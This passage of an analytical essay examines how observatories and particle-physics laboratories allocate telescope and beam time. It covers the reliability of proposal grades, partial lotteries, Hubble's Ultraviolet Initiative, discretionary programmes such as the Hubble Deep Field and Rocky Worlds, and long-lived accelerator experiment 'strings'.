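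STScI's *Selection Criteria and Scoring System* for Hubble proposals gives the top grade for impact to work that could be "transformative", but suitability and feasibility count for a third of the overall grade. Suppose a daring project gets 1, the best grade, for both kinds of impact and 4 for suitability and feasibility, while a solid one gets 2, 2 and 1. The solid project ranks higher, with an average of 1.67 against 2.00. Whether that is too cautious depends on how likely the daring project is to work and how much it would be worth if it did, and averaging the grades does not weigh one against the other.

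Averaging across reviewers may also favour safe work. A proposal that half the panel loves and half dislikes will lose to one that everybody quite likes. ESO partly guards against this by letting the panel discuss proposals with very mixed grades, even if their average would normally eliminate them. These studies do not show that committees are too cautious about ideas, though they may well be.

### What it costs to favour a subject

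If committees' grades are only partly reliable, a director who passes over a higher-graded proposal to favour a subject loses less merit, on average, than the grades suggest. Suppose each grade G is the proposal's true merit T plus an unrelated error, with higher grades now meaning better proposals. The reliability r is the share of the variation in grades that comes from true merit:

r = Var(T) / Var(G)

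It is also the correlation one would expect between two similar panels working independently. The best straight-line estimate of a proposal's merit starts from the average and moves r times as far as the grade does, because the slope of that line is Cov(T, G) / Var(G), which equals r. When we subtract one proposal's estimate from another's, the average cancels:

expected true gap = r × gap in grades

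If r = 0.4 and two proposals' grades differ by 0.5 standard deviations, choosing the lower-graded one reduces expected merit by about 0.2 standard deviations of the grades. If merit and error both follow bell curves, the lower-graded proposal is better about 39% of the time.

Patat's results suggest realistic values of r. A standard formula gives the reliability of n referees' average grade as nr₁ / (1 + (n − 1)r₁), where r₁ is the reliability of a single referee's grade. With r₁ = 0.22, the formula gives 0.46 for three referees and 0.63 for six, almost the same as Patat's simulated 0.62. A half-standard-deviation gap would therefore mean a loss of about 0.11 with one referee, 0.23 with three and 0.31 with six. These figures are for grades given before discussion. Panelists agree more afterwards partly because they have influenced one another, so using their later agreement as r could overstate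 how informative their grades are.

The loss to a whole programme depends on how far down the list the director goes. Suppose a telescope accepts 20 equally long projects and the director replaces five of them with proposals from a favoured subject. If the five gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, they total 1.5, and with r = 0.4 the expected loss is 0.6, or 0.03 per project across all 20. The first replacements add little to the loss because they come from just below the line, and each further one adds more.

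The calculation assumes that both subjects have the same average merit. If the favoured subject's proposals are weaker on average by an amount m, the expected loss increases by (1 − r)m. With r = 0.4 and m = 0.5, that adds 0.3 to the original 0.2, so most of the loss comes from the difference between the subjects. This difference matters more when the grades are less reliable. Observatories that adjust every panel's grades to the same average, as ESO did, cannot detect this difference from the adjusted grades.

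The formula also assumes that reviewers' errors are random. Favouring a young field that reviewers undervalue harms the programme less than the formula predicts, and may even improve it, while favouring a fashionable field that they overrate does more harm than predicted. High agreement within a panel would not rule out either bias.

The formula also works badly when a few projects matter far more than the rest. An average loss of 0.2 could consist of many harmless swaps and one missed discovery. A low r makes the expected loss small because the committee knows little about which proposal is better, even though one may be far better than the other.

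### Drawing lots in the middle

Some people conclude that committees should stop ranking proposals they can't reliably tell apart. In a partial lottery, reviewers accept the clearly best applications, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots among the rest. The full title of Tremblay's paper calls for drawing lots among Webb's middle-ranked proposals. A British competition for AI computing time also uses a draw.

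Between 2017 and 2021, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany drew lots among applications that reviewers had placed in the middle group. Jerabkova and colleagues report that more women, early-career researchers and people from under-represented disciplines won grants. The foundation found no discernible difference between the results of projects chosen by lot and those chosen by reviewers. This comparison is more informative than most because it includes projects that reviewers would have passed over. But those projects all came from the middle group, so the comparison does not test reviewers' decisions about the best and worst applications.

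A draw discards some information. If two proposals are 0.5 standard deviations apart and r is 0.4, picking one at random loses 0.1 on average, since half the time the draw picks the higher-graded proposal anyway. If they are 0.1 apart, the loss is 0.02. So a draw makes sense within a narrow band of grades, but the loss grows as the band widens. Reviewers also decide which proposals enter the band, and the draw doesn't remove any bias in that decision.

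Another response to this uncertainty is to review the middle-ranked proposals more carefully. In a study cited by Patat, Snell suggests that panels should discuss only these. This would help if discussion improves accuracy, but the evidence from ESO and ALMA does not show that it does. Adding independent reviewers would help more predictably, but Patat's simulation suggests that a facility would need a great many of them.

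In a survey that Jerabkova and colleagues mention, a significant majority of researchers opposed using a lottery for grants, although the Volkswagen Foundation's own grantees thought it fairer. Applicants may find it easier to accept a panel's reasons than a random draw, even if another panel would have decided differently. A lottery also rewards submitting many proposals, because each one that reaches the middle band is another entry in the draw. A facility would probably need to limit entries per team.

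A director could also favour a subject by choosing its proposals first when grades in the middle band are nearly tied. If that subject's proposals are as good on average as the others, this sacrifices no more merit than drawing lots. However, it favours the same subject in every round, whereas a draw gives every subject in the band the same chance.

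## Reserving telescope time for a chosen subject

Some observatories go beyond breaking near-ties in favour of a chosen subject. They suggest how much time reviewers should give it, fix its share in advance, or use director's discretionary time, which the head of a facility can grant outside the normal committee round. A suggested share changes a few decisions at most, but a director can commit hundreds of hours to a project that no committee has ranked.

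### Hubble's Ultraviolet Initiative

Astronomers use ultraviolet light to study very hot stars, gas falling into black holes and atmospheres escaping from planets. The Earth's atmosphere blocks most of it, and Webb works at longer wavelengths, so this work depends heavily on Hubble. In *Report of the Working Group on Strategic Exoplanet Initiatives*, Redfield, Batalha and colleagues (2024) estimated that a comparable ultraviolet telescope was at least 15 to 20 years from operation. Hubble may be gone by then, since *Building a Roadmap for Hubble Science into the 2030s* (2026) gives 2033 as the likely date for its re-entry unless NASA pays for a mission to raise its orbit. An ultraviolet project that is turned down this year may therefore have no other telescope to use later, while a visible-light project may find one. STScI can favour ultraviolet work for this reason without claiming that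 it matters more than other astronomy.

The institute began its Ultraviolet Initiative in Cycle 21. According to STScI's *HST Special Initiatives* for Cycle 33, new observations must use one of the listed instrument settings for wavelengths shorter than 320 nanometres, and the ultraviolet part must be essential to the science. A proposal for ultraviolet observations alone meets the second condition automatically, while a mixed one has to justify the ultraviolet part. Applicants who qualify tick a box in the application software. A purely visible-light study can't qualify, which makes crude relabelling difficult. A team could still add some ultraviolet images to a mostly visible-light project, if reviewers accept that the images are essential.

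Checking the box used to have more effect. In Cycle 27, STScI gave the panels and the executive committee ultraviolet orbit allocations, which its *HST Cycle 27 Special Initiatives* described as "advisory, not quotas", so reviewers could assign fewer orbits if they found too few good proposals. The allocations still applied in Cycle 29, according to STScI's *HST Special Initiatives* for that round. By Cycle 33 the institute had dropped them, and flagged proposals now get no extra time or extra weight in grading. The flag only draws reviewers' attention to a project's use of an ability unique to Hubble.

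STScI published enough figures for Cycle 33 to compare flagged proposals with the rest:

| | Flagged ultraviolet | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 322 | 478 |
| Proposals accepted | 63 (19.6%) | 88 (18.4%) |
| Orbits requested | 8,731 | 8,916 |
| Orbits accepted | 1,424 (16.3%) | 1,307 (14.7%) |

The gap in success rates is about one percentage point, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of three. Flagged proposals accounted for 49% of the orbits requested and 52% of those accepted. If the institute had divided the orbits exactly in proportion to requests, flagged proposals would have received 73 fewer. That is less than one large project, and one flagged project, the HyperDeep Ultraviolet Field, received 124.

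Flagged projects also use some of their orbits for observations outside the ultraviolet. About 34% of the main observing in the accepted programme uses detectors that record only ultraviolet light. Another 53% uses a camera that can take either ultraviolet or visible images, and the published summary does not give separate figures for them. The true ultraviolet share could therefore be well below 52% or somewhat above it.

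STScI still asks reviewers to give "particular consideration" to one group of ultraviolet proposals, those for analysing archived data or developing theory. Three of these 26 proposals succeeded in Cycle 33, compared with eight of the other 54 in the same category. The numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that the request helped.

Judging what the initiative achieved would require knowing how much of Hubble's time went to ultraviolet observations before Cycle 21, but the STScI list of the initiative's programmes starts with that cycle. Even with the earlier figure, a before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because astronauts had installed a powerful new ultraviolet spectrograph in 2009, which would have raised demand anyway. For Cycles 27 to 29, STScI announced that its director would also devote 600 to 1,000 discretionary orbits to an ultraviolet study of star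 formation.

The end of the advisory allocations might offer a better test. If the ultraviolet share of accepted orbits fell when STScI dropped the allocations, while the share of requests stayed the same, the allocations had probably been changing reviewers' decisions. Requests seem to have held steady in recent years. STScI's *Cycle30 Submission Statistics* counted 380 flagged proposals out of more than 1,000, or at most 37%, and the proportion in Cycle 33 was 40%. Some of these proposals may only have been relabelled, though, since eligible applicants lose nothing by ticking the box.

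Hubble's Cycle 33 also had a flag for long-term monitoring proposals. These too got no extra time or weight, yet 14 of 28 succeeded, compared with about 18% of all other proposals. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. These projects often return to objects that Hubble observed years ago, so applicants may have found it unusually easy to show that only Hubble could do the work. Reviewers may also have responded to the flag. Only the second explanation would mean that the initiative had directed telescope time toward long-term monitoring, and the success rate alone can't distinguish between the two.

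### The Fundamental Physics initiative

In 2017 a working group asked STScI's director for a much stronger commitment to a different subject, the laws of nature. *HST and Fundamental Physics* (Dalal, Dvorkin and colleagues, 2017) proposed that Hubble spend about 500 orbits a year for three years on questions such as what dark matter is. Five hundred orbits is almost a fifth of those on offer in Cycle 33. The group's highest priority was the present expansion rate of the universe. Measurements with pulsating stars and exploding stars gave 73.2 kilometres per second per megaparsec, while the rate inferred from the universe's oldest light was 67.8. An unknown error or new physics could explain the difference. The group estimated that a convincing answer, cross-checked by independent methods, could take 500 to 1,000 orbits.

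Dalal and colleagues doubted that ordinary panels could select such projects well. Astronomers mostly use Hubble to discover and describe objects, and even an incomplete sample of objects can be interesting. But a measurement of the expansion rate is worth little unless the team has controlled every important source of error, and a panel that reads a proposal once cannot question the team about that. The group therefore suggested a two-stage review. Teams would submit a preliminary proposal, a panel with stable membership would send back written questions, and the full proposal would include the answers. Teams could also get a little money for modelling before they asked for most of the telescope time. Proposals that would add only modestly to existing data would stay in the ordinary round. Each year the institute would weigh the recommended projects against other large Hubble proposals,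 so the 500 orbits would have been a flexible target.

In Cycle 27, STScI added a tick-box for proposals in fundamental physics. It encouraged these proposals and promised that experts in the appropriate field would review them, but it set no orbits aside and suggested that teams consider pilot studies because resources were limited. The initiative is not on the lists for Cycles 33 and 34. For Cycle 34, STScI's *HST Special Initiatives* adds a flag for work that prepares for the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a future NASA telescope.

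The institute was giving ultraviolet astronomy both advisory allocations and discretionary orbits at the time, so it had ways to reserve time for a subject. Ultraviolet astronomy was easier to reserve time for, partly because staff can check which wavelength a proposal uses, whereas many studies of galaxies could claim to bear on dark matter. The case for ultraviolet observations also rests on a deadline that all astronomers can see. Cosmologists can still win Hubble time through the ordinary process, but usually in smaller amounts. For example, a project accepted in Cycle 33 to do cosmology with a delayed supernova received 26 orbits over two cycles.

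### Fixed shares

A fixed share guarantees time for a subject, whatever its researchers request. NASA built the Infrared Telescope Facility, a three-metre telescope on Maunakea in Hawaii, in the 1970s to support the Voyager missions to the outer planets. NASA still reserves at least half of the telescope's observing time for the solar system. Astronomers have used it to watch a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, work out what near-Earth asteroids are made of and observe Jupiter while a spacecraft orbits it. Much of this work needs either observations over many years or time on a particular date set by a spacecraft's path. A committee that allocates time afresh every few months can't easily promise either.

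Such a guarantee can lower other applicants' chances of getting time. Suppose a telescope has 100 nights, planetary astronomers request 150 and everyone else requests 450. Under proportional allocation, both groups would get one in six of the nights they requested, which gives planetary astronomers 25 nights. If the observatory reserves half the time for planetary astronomy, planetary astronomers would get 50 nights, or one in three of those they requested, while everyone else would get one in nine.

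If grades in both groups follow the same bell curve, the weakest successful planetary proposal is 0.43 standard deviations above average, and the weakest successful proposal from the other group is 1.22 above. With a reliability of 0.4, the expected difference in merit between them is about 0.32 standard deviations. This gap overstates the reservation's effect on the whole programme. The programme's average grade falls by only about 0.10 standard deviations, and its expected merit by about 0.04, because most of the accepted proposals either would have succeeded without the reservation or replaced proposals that were only slightly better.

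A fixed share can also be too big. If planetary astronomers requested only 40 nights, the observatory would have to accept all their proposals and would still have ten nights left over. It needs a rule for releasing surplus time, or it will give nights to proposals that reviewers think are poor.

Since the mid-2010s, NASA and the US National Science Foundation have devoted the national observatory's share of WIYN, a 3.5-metre telescope at Kitt Peak in Arizona, mainly to exoplanet research. That share is about 40% of the telescope's time. A 2012 review for the foundation had recommended that it stop funding WIYN, so astronomers in other fields might have lost their national access even if NASA had not been interested in exoplanets. They may therefore have lost less to the exoplanet programme than it appears.

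NASA also paid for NEID, a spectrograph on WIYN that detects planets by the slight wobble they cause in their stars. Astronomers used it to refine the mass of GJ 3929 b, a roughly Earth-sized planet. *GJ 3929 b as the First Complete Rocky Worlds DDT Data Set* (Connors, Monaghan and colleagues, 2026) still relies on that measurement to study whether the planet has an atmosphere. The measurement is a useful result from a telescope that might have lost its public funding. However, exoplanet researchers got a new instrument as well as reserved time, and the time alone might have produced much less.

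NASA has reserved most of the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope's five-year primary mission for three core surveys, leaving at least a quarter for surveys that astronomers propose. The core surveys will map galaxies over a wide area of sky, search for distant supernovae and monitor crowded star fields for signs of planets. NASA designed the telescope largely for this work, so an open competition for every hour would make little sense.

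A survey share is less exclusive than a subject share because Roman's images will be open to everyone. Someone who studies small nearby galaxies can look for them in images that NASA took to study dark energy. Roman's plans have also begun to affect demand for Hubble, and STScI lets astronomers flag Hubble proposals that prepare for Roman. Astronomers submitted 21 such proposals in Cycle 33, and six succeeded. One of these, a 56-orbit study of unusually bright supernovae, also carried the ultraviolet flag. The team may have designed the study with Roman in mind, or they may just have selected every flag that applied.

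### The Hubble Deep Field

In December 1995 Robert Williams, then director of the Space Telescope Science Institute, used about 150 orbits of his discretionary time on Hubble to photograph one nearly blank patch of sky. Several colleagues thought this was a mistake. John Bahcall, an astrophysicist who had campaigned for Hubble's construction, expected very long exposures to reveal few galaxies that ground-based telescopes had missed. Astronauts had corrected Hubble's flawed mirror only two years earlier, and a picture of almost nothing would have been another public embarrassment.

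The picture, called the Hubble Deep Field, contained about 3,000 galaxies, some so distant that their light had left them when the universe was young. Williams released the data within weeks, although Hubble observers normally had exclusive use of their data for a year. Teams at the Keck telescopes soon measured distances to many of the galaxies, and others observed the same patch in infrared light, radio waves and X-rays. Each set of observations made the others more useful, so astronomers with new instruments had a good reason to observe the patch too.

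Later directors used discretionary time for a matching field in the southern sky and for the still deeper Ultra Deep Field. Ordinary committees have since supported the kind of project that discretionary time started. Reid and colleagues present the HyperDeep Ultraviolet Field, which competed in the normal Cycle 33 round, as the next step from the 1995 picture. It is less clear whether committees would have started such projects on their own. Panels preferred small projects in those years, so a committee would probably not have approved the Deep Field in 1995, but it might have approved several smaller versions.

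STScI tried to get the same effect with its ultraviolet study of star formation, later named ULLYSES. STScI's *HST New and Important Features* for Cycle 29 invited astronomers to propose complementary observations, and gave those the committee recommended priority over the director's own programme where the two conflicted. Interest in further Hubble observations seems to have been modest by Cycle 33, when one supporting proposal won four orbits. The archive may matter more to the programme's users than new observations, since anyone can analyse its data without applying for telescope time.

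### Rocky Worlds

The largest recent example concerns planets orbiting red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Red dwarfs make up about three quarters of the Milky Way's ordinary stars, and many have rocky planets, but their flares and ultraviolet light may strip away those planets' atmospheres. Astronomers call the suspected boundary between planets that keep their atmospheres and those that lose them the "cosmic shoreline". Which side of it a planet falls on depends on how strongly the planet's gravity holds its gas and how much high-energy radiation it has received.

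In April 2023 STScI convened a working group and asked it, among other things, to design an exoplanet programme using about 500 hours of the director's discretionary time on Webb. The institute had chosen the broad subject and the amount of time before it consulted anyone. The director was choosing a question within an already popular field, since exoplanets and their formation took about a third of Webb's time. If outside observers get 5,000 hours a year, as the group assumed, 500 hours over three years would add only about 10% to what exoplanet researchers were already winning.

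Redfield and colleagues received 42 short white papers and 75 survey responses, and held three public meetings. They read the white papers with names removed and decided not to choose by popularity. The most common suggestion, at 31%, was a broad survey of the atmospheres of larger planets, and another 29% of suggestions were for rocky planets and slightly bigger ones. The group reduced the suggestions to six concepts and voted. A survey of rocky planets got 60% of first choices and a survey of giant planets got 40%. Two subgroups then worked out each option in detail, and in a final anonymous vote 90% chose the rocky planets.

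Their main argument was that disappointing early results could discourage committees from continuing the search. Hot planets are easiest to observe, so astronomers study them first. If those turn out to be bare rock, a committee may hesitate to spend far more time on cooler planets, even though these are more likely to have kept their air. Each cautious decision would be reasonable, but the question of whether any of these planets have atmospheres could stay open for years. A survey that fixes its aims in advance can continue through early failures, and finding no atmospheres would also answer the question. The group wanted the survey done early so that astronomers would have years left to follow up promising results with Webb.

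The director accepted the idea. In its policy for the programme, named Rocky Worlds, STScI planned to use around 500 hours on Webb and 250 orbits on Hubble, which would measure the stars' ultraviolet light. It expected to observe more than a dozen planets, but STScI's *Webb and Hubble's Rocky Worlds Program Is Fully Underway* (2025) lists nine. The institute aimed to name the first targets a month before a Webb deadline so that others could propose related work. Its staff run the observations with advice from a council of outside scientists. Neither group may submit papers on the data until the data have been public for at least two weeks. Projects from the ordinary round generally take priority over the programme's observations.

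Webb observes each planet as it passes behind its star. The total light drops slightly, and the size of the drop shows how brightly the planet's day side glows. A bare rock has a very hot day side, so the drop is relatively large. An atmosphere usually makes the drop smaller, because it can carry heat to the night side and because any carbon dioxide in it absorbs light at the wavelength Webb uses. The team checks the results after a few observations and again later, and stops if it has ruled out the atmospheres it set out to test.

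GJ 3929 b was the first planet to go through this process. In *The JWST Rocky Worlds DDT Program reveals GJ 3929b to likely be a bare rock*, Xue and colleagues (2025) reported a drop of 160 parts per million from the first two observations. Connors and colleagues added two more observations and got 118, with an uncertainty of 22. Their result is still consistent with a bare rock, but also with a thin atmosphere, and firmly excludes only thick carbon dioxide atmospheres of the usual kind. Their four measurements ranged from 60 to 190, which suggests that two observations were too few for a confident conclusion.

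Even a clear result for this planet would have done little to answer the main question. It had the lowest priority score of the nine targets, so it was among the least likely to have an atmosphere. *An empirical determination of the Cosmic Shoreline* (2025) found that the lack of a detected atmosphere matched its own prediction. In STScI's *First Completed Rocky Worlds Program Observations Open New Era in Exoplanet Studies* (2026), the programme's leader, Néstor Espinoza, called the planet a "proving ground" for the method.

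Most of the work is still to be done. The completed Webb observations listed in STScI's *Rocky Worlds DDT* status report totaled about 88 hours by mid-October 2026. Stellar flares affected the first two observations of LHS 1140 b, and the schedule for that planet now runs to November 2027 instead of ending early that year as planned. The public data, which Bell and Dos Santos maintain in *Rocky Worlds DDT* (2025), included Webb observations of four planets by 24 November 2026.

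### Proposals that followed Rocky Worlds

Other astronomers have already built on the programme. Diamond-Lowe (2026), its deputy leader, reported that committees had approved complementary projects on Webb and Hubble, and that users had downloaded 764 files. In June 2026, STScI's *Join the Rocky Worlds DDT Community Involvement Initiative* (2026) announced a forum where teams can coordinate follow-up observations and share their plans.

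The clearest case is "Shoring Up the Cosmic Shoreline", a project that won 108 Hubble orbits over three years in Cycle 33, along with time on two X-ray telescopes. It will measure the high-energy radiation of the stars in Rocky Worlds so that astronomers can place their planets more accurately relative to the shoreline. It was one of only seven projects that the executive committee's review added to the accepted programme that year. Its telescope time came from the ordinary competition, so discretionary time in one round led a committee to give more time to the same subject in another.

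It is harder to say how much of this research would not have happened without Rocky Worlds. STScI's list of ultraviolet programmes appears to include the same project under a later title, led by Kevin France. France served on the working group that recommended Rocky Worlds and sits on the programme's advisory council. STScI's rules allow advisers to submit related proposals, and Hubble's reviewers did not know who had written this one. Before Rocky Worlds existed, France was already studying the radiation of such stars and had won Hubble time for it in Cycle 31. Diamond-Lowe also won 47 orbits in that round to observe five red dwarfs whose planets Webb would test for atmospheres. Rocky Worlds probably influenced the new team's choice of stars, but the team might well have proposed something similar anyway.

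The same doubt applies to Webb. Connors and colleagues list seven rocky planets that astronomers had observed with the same technique outside the programme. Most receive much more heat from their stars than the Rocky Worlds targets do, so what the programme most plausibly added is the cooler planets. These need more observations, and the working group feared that committees would avoid them. Nobody can check directly whether committees would have done so, because the director funded the survey before a committee could turn it down.

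### What famous successes leave out

Directors who want to steer research often cite the Hubble Deep Field, which astronomers remember because it succeeded. If ten directors each back a bold project with an independent 20% chance of becoming famous, there is an 89% chance that at least one will, though most probably won't. To judge how well directors choose, one would have to list all the large discretionary programmes before looking at their results, including those that produced only a few routine papers.

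Most discretionary projects are very different from the Deep Field. STScI's *HST DD* list includes three orbits on a galaxy whose gravity distorts the light of another, four on a nearby supernova of a rare kind, and seven to catch a supernova's delayed reappearance. A director approves these mainly because the observations can't be postponed until the next committee meets. They show that discretionary time is useful in an emergency, but choosing a subject that deserves more attention for years takes a different skill.

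Weak initiatives are quickly forgotten. Hubble has an initiative for small exoplanets found by NASA's TESS satellite. An advisory committee recommended it after wide consultation, but it attracted only one proposal in Cycle 33, which was unsuccessful. Hubble no longer lists its Fundamental Physics initiative. Anyone who studied only the Deep Field and its successors would overestimate how eagerly astronomers respond when an observatory favours a subject.

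This account also leaves out the projects that lost time. The average observing project in Cycle 33 received 21 orbits, so the Deep Field's 150 orbits would support about seven such projects. A full comparison would weigh the Deep Field against seven good projects that nobody carried out, plus the work that follow-up observers gave up on other telescopes. The Deep Field would very likely still prove more valuable, but a less spectacular programme might not.

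Open data make the comparison even harder. Williams chose an unusual target and also gave everyone the results at once. Some of the follow-up must have come from the open data, which might have attracted more users to an ordinary project too. Frontier Fields, ULLYSES and Rocky Worlds all combined a chosen subject with quick public release, so we can't tell from their popularity how much each factor contributed. An observatory could learn more by releasing data from some large committee-selected projects equally quickly and comparing how many people use each dataset.

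Rocky Worlds should eventually be easier to judge than the Deep Field because STScI published the question, the planned hours and the list of planets before it had the results. If most of the nine planets turn out to be bare rock, the failures will be as visible as any success, and they would help the next committee decide whether to give Webb time to a cool planet around a red dwarf.

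## Long commitments to a few experiments at particle accelerators

Particle physicists usually have to build their instrument as well as design the experiment, whereas the astronomers who designed the Rocky Worlds survey could use Webb, which was already in orbit. The finished detector may occupy the end of a beamline for years. A laboratory therefore makes few decisions about access, and each can shape a field for a decade.

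Laboratories used to make many smaller decisions. Between 1964 and 1974, CERN typically ran about ten experiments a year, each for a month and with fewer than ten physicists (Di Lella, 2014, *Experiments at CERN in the Decade 1964 – 1974*). By 1981, a single CERN experiment, UA1, had about 130 scientists and a detector weighing around 2,000 tons.

### From letter of intent to first data

At most accelerator laboratories, a programme advisory committee of physicists assesses proposals. A team with an ambitious idea may start with a letter of intent. TRIUMF, Canada's particle physics laboratory, asks for one when an experiment needs something it doesn't yet have, such as a purer beam or major new equipment. The letter should also estimate the beam time required, according to TRIUMF's *Subatomic Physics EEC Approval Process* (2025).

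A full proposal has to justify that estimate. Bodnarczuk (1990), in *The Social Structure of “Experimental” Strings at Fermilab*, explains that physicists work backwards from the number of events they want to record. Suppose a team wants to record 10,000 decays of a rare particle and expects one for every ten trillion protons, so it needs 10¹⁷ protons. If the accelerator delivers 15 trillion in each pulse and the team gets a third of them, it needs 20,000 pulses, or about two weeks of uninterrupted running at one pulse a minute.

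Protons were scarce at Fermilab, the laboratory near Chicago where Bodnarczuk worked. He estimated that the experiments proposed for its 1993 run would together need about 50 trillion protons at a time, but the accelerator could supply only 15 trillion. Neutrinos interact with matter billions of times less often than pions, another particle used in beams, so a neutrino experiment uses far more protons. Approving one leaves fewer protons for everybody else.

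The committee hears the team in person, and then the director decides. Fermilab's director gave a neutrino experiment called MINERvA "Stage I approval" on the committee's recommendation (Fermilab 2004). Stage I approval is an early step. After the director gave it to upgrades of two large detectors in 2002, the laboratory and then the Department of Energy reviewed the upgrades' design, cost and schedule.

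A shortage of money can delay even an experiment the committee likes. In 2009 Fermilab's committee found that P-989, a plan to measure the magnetism of a particle called the muon, met the criteria for Stage I approval. But the laboratory had little money or staff to spare, and the committee urged the team to seek substantial funding outside the Department of Energy. The experiment eventually went ahead, and its physicists announced their final result in June 2025.

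UA1 moved much faster. In *AIP Study of Multi-Institutional Collaborations*, Genuth, Galison and colleagues trace it to a study week in spring 1977, when about 35 physicists discussed how to detect the products of proton-antiproton collisions. The team submitted a proposal of more than 150 pages in January 1978, defended it before CERN's experiments committee and won approval that June. The detector began taking data three years later. Politics probably helped shape the team. Some British physicists feared that the new collider would disrupt other experiments, and UA1's leader, Carlo Rubbia, went to Britain to recruit groups, which gave them a stake in the collider.

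An approved experiment can still lose its money, people or beam. Genuth and colleagues describe a physicist who helped design an experiment but could not take part, because his university colleagues controlled the research funds and did not think the experiment suited their department. They also studied four experiments at colliders, where two beams meet head-on. Members of all four teams said they had stopped while there was still useful data to collect, either because the accelerator was in decline or because they could not control its energy. Laboratories had been moving their best staff to the next machine, which suggests that a director can end an experiment without formally cancelling it.

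### One experiment leads to another

A team that had built a detector had good reason to keep using it. Bodnarczuk calls the space at the end of a beamline "experimental real estate" and says teams moved in "with the explicit goal of not moving out". If another team applied for the space, the occupants argued that their own next results would be more important. If that failed, they tried to get the newcomers to use parts of the old detector, which improved the occupants' chances of returning later.

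His main example is a series of four Fermilab experiments. Physicists proposed the first, E-516, in October 1976 to study particles containing the charm quark, a constituent of matter discovered two years earlier. The proposal suggested reusing the detector later at higher energy and with a different beam, and three more experiments did so. Each kept most of the equipment and a core of the same people, and the last was due to start its second run in January 1991. Approval took 33 months for the second proposal, perhaps because it depended on an accelerator that Fermilab was still building, but only one month for the third and seven for the fourth. By then the detector was so familiar at Fermilab that the team did not include a drawing of it.

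Physicists call a series of experiments that continue earlier work by some of the same organisers a string. Genuth and colleagues interviewed members of 19 American experiments approved between 1973 and 1984. Fifteen of these directed a beam at a fixed target, and 11 of the 15 were continuations of this kind. Because the sample includes only approved experiments, it can't show how often committees turned away newcomers to make room for an established team.

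An experienced team with a working detector is often a good choice because it can start sooner and improve the equipment in ways that a new team could not. The second charm experiment, for example, added silicon sensors that could locate the point where a charmed particle decayed. But Genuth and colleagues found that teams running strings of experiments mostly avoided risky new technology, apparently because a failure might weaken their claim to more beam time. Teams also learned what to tell committees. One spokesperson wanted more data to search for subtle effects, but asked for beam time to make one specific, very difficult measurement. The team got the time and never made the measurement, though a member recalled that "we did a lot of other things."

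The longer each programme occupies an experimental hall, the fewer chances a laboratory's director has to change its research. A laboratory with 15 halls can start five new programmes a year if each lasts three years, but only one if each lasts fifteen. The historian Lillian Hoddeson argues that competition for resources turned Fermilab's largest experiments into lasting institutions that conducted "effectively unending experiments".

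### Opening the laboratory to outsiders

Newcomers had an even harder time where the laboratory's own staff controlled the beams, as strong in-house groups did at Brookhaven and Berkeley. Bodnarczuk says that joining the staff was the best way to get beam time under this system. In 1963 Leon Lederman, a physicist at Columbia University, called for a "truly national laboratory" that would exist mainly to serve outside users. Robert Wilson, Fermilab's first director, adopted the idea. At Fermilab, a team had to persuade the managers that its physics was worth doing and that it had enough people to do it. Lederman ran Fermilab from 1979 to 1989, and Hoddeson and Kolb (2011), in *Vision to Reality*, credit his plans for a community of users with helping to make it one of the world's major laboratories.

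Outside teams still benefited from having a physicist from the host laboratory as a member, who could help with computer time and installation. Twelve of the 19 experiments that Genuth and colleagues studied had such members, and three of the other seven had groups within commuting distance. SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, had a reputation as the least friendly to visitors. Its physicists replied that people who could work on an experiment full time ran it better.

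Particle physicists needed their own workshops and engineers, which favoured large institutions. Visitors to accelerator-based X-ray facilities, by contrast, can use stations that staff have already equipped. In 1978 Walter Thirring, an Austrian theorist, warned CERN that small laboratories would struggle to compete as experiments grew. CERN's managers wanted the smaller member countries to take part, and a group from Vienna joined the UA1 experiment soon afterwards, although the UA1 team had initially doubted the group's strength.

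### Pickering's account of the 1970s

When committees assign beamlines to experiments for years, their expectations may influence what a field discovers. The best-known argument of this kind is in the sociologist Andrew Pickering's *Constructing Quarks* (1984), which describes a change from "old" to "new" physics at CERN, Fermilab, SLAC and other laboratories during the 1970s.

When protons collide at high energy, they usually only graze each other, and the particles they produce carry on at small angles to the beam. The old physics concentrated on these common "soft" collisions and on cataloguing short-lived particles, while the new physics concentrated on rarer events. Some were violent collisions that threw particles out sideways, which suggested that something small and hard inside one proton had struck something similar inside the other. Others involved electrons, muons or neutrinos,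 which physicists could use to probe the proton's interior. Theorists explained these events with quarks, the constituents of protons, and with a new family of theories about the forces between particles.

Pickering thought that theorists and experimenters reinforced each other's choices. Experimenters produced data for quark theorists to explain, and the theorists' explanations suggested further experiments, so each group gave the other good professional reasons to continue. He wrote that physicists accepted one important discovery, the weak neutral current, because they could "ply their trade more profitably" if it was real. He also thought that physics could have developed successfully without quarks.

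Some experiments support the idea that expectations limited what physicists could see. CERN opened the first proton–proton collider in 1971, but its detectors could not at first properly study particles that flew out sideways, and physicists only later understood how important these were, according to Physics Today's *The evolution of hadron collider experiments*. Similarly, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab was originally designed to record only collisions that produced a muon. It would have missed every neutral-current event, in which a neutrino hits a target and leaves as a neutrino, without producing a muon. The team changed the design after others stressed the theoretical importance of looking for these events, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998).

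Theory could also affect which groups got money. One group told Genuth and colleagues that funders had rejected a proposal much like its own, then were generous to a second version once theorists could predict what the experiment should find.

The list of approved experiments shows how long such choices could last. Physicists proposed the detector for Fermilab's string of charm experiments less than two years after the discovery of charm, and it was still in use in the 1990s. Anyone who wanted that beamline for soft collisions would have had to displace an established team. But committees would have approved more charm experiments after 1974 whether they were following fashion or evidence, so we can't tell which it was from the number of approvals in each subject. We can learn more from what physicists were looking for when they made the main discoveries.

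### Results that nobody had planned

Physicists were often looking for something else when they made a discovery. Galison points out in *How the first neutral-current experiments ended* (1983) that physicists had designed both of the experiments that found neutral currents to do something very different. At the start of the 1970s, theorists had no pressing need for neutral currents, and earlier experiments had suggested that these currents were rare or absent. David Cline, who worked on the Fermilab experiment, had long believed that they did not exist, but he changed his mind after repeated checks and wrote, "I don't see how to make these effects go away".

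Electron-scattering experiments at SLAC also undermined the old physics before the discovery of charm. A member of the team recalls in *Science fashions and scientific fact*, published in Physics Today, that the experimenters had not set out to find quarks. By 1973 their results had ruled out the fashionable soft-scattering explanations, although theorists had tried hard to save them. If committees and theorists had simply been protecting their existing commitments, those explanations should have lasted longer.

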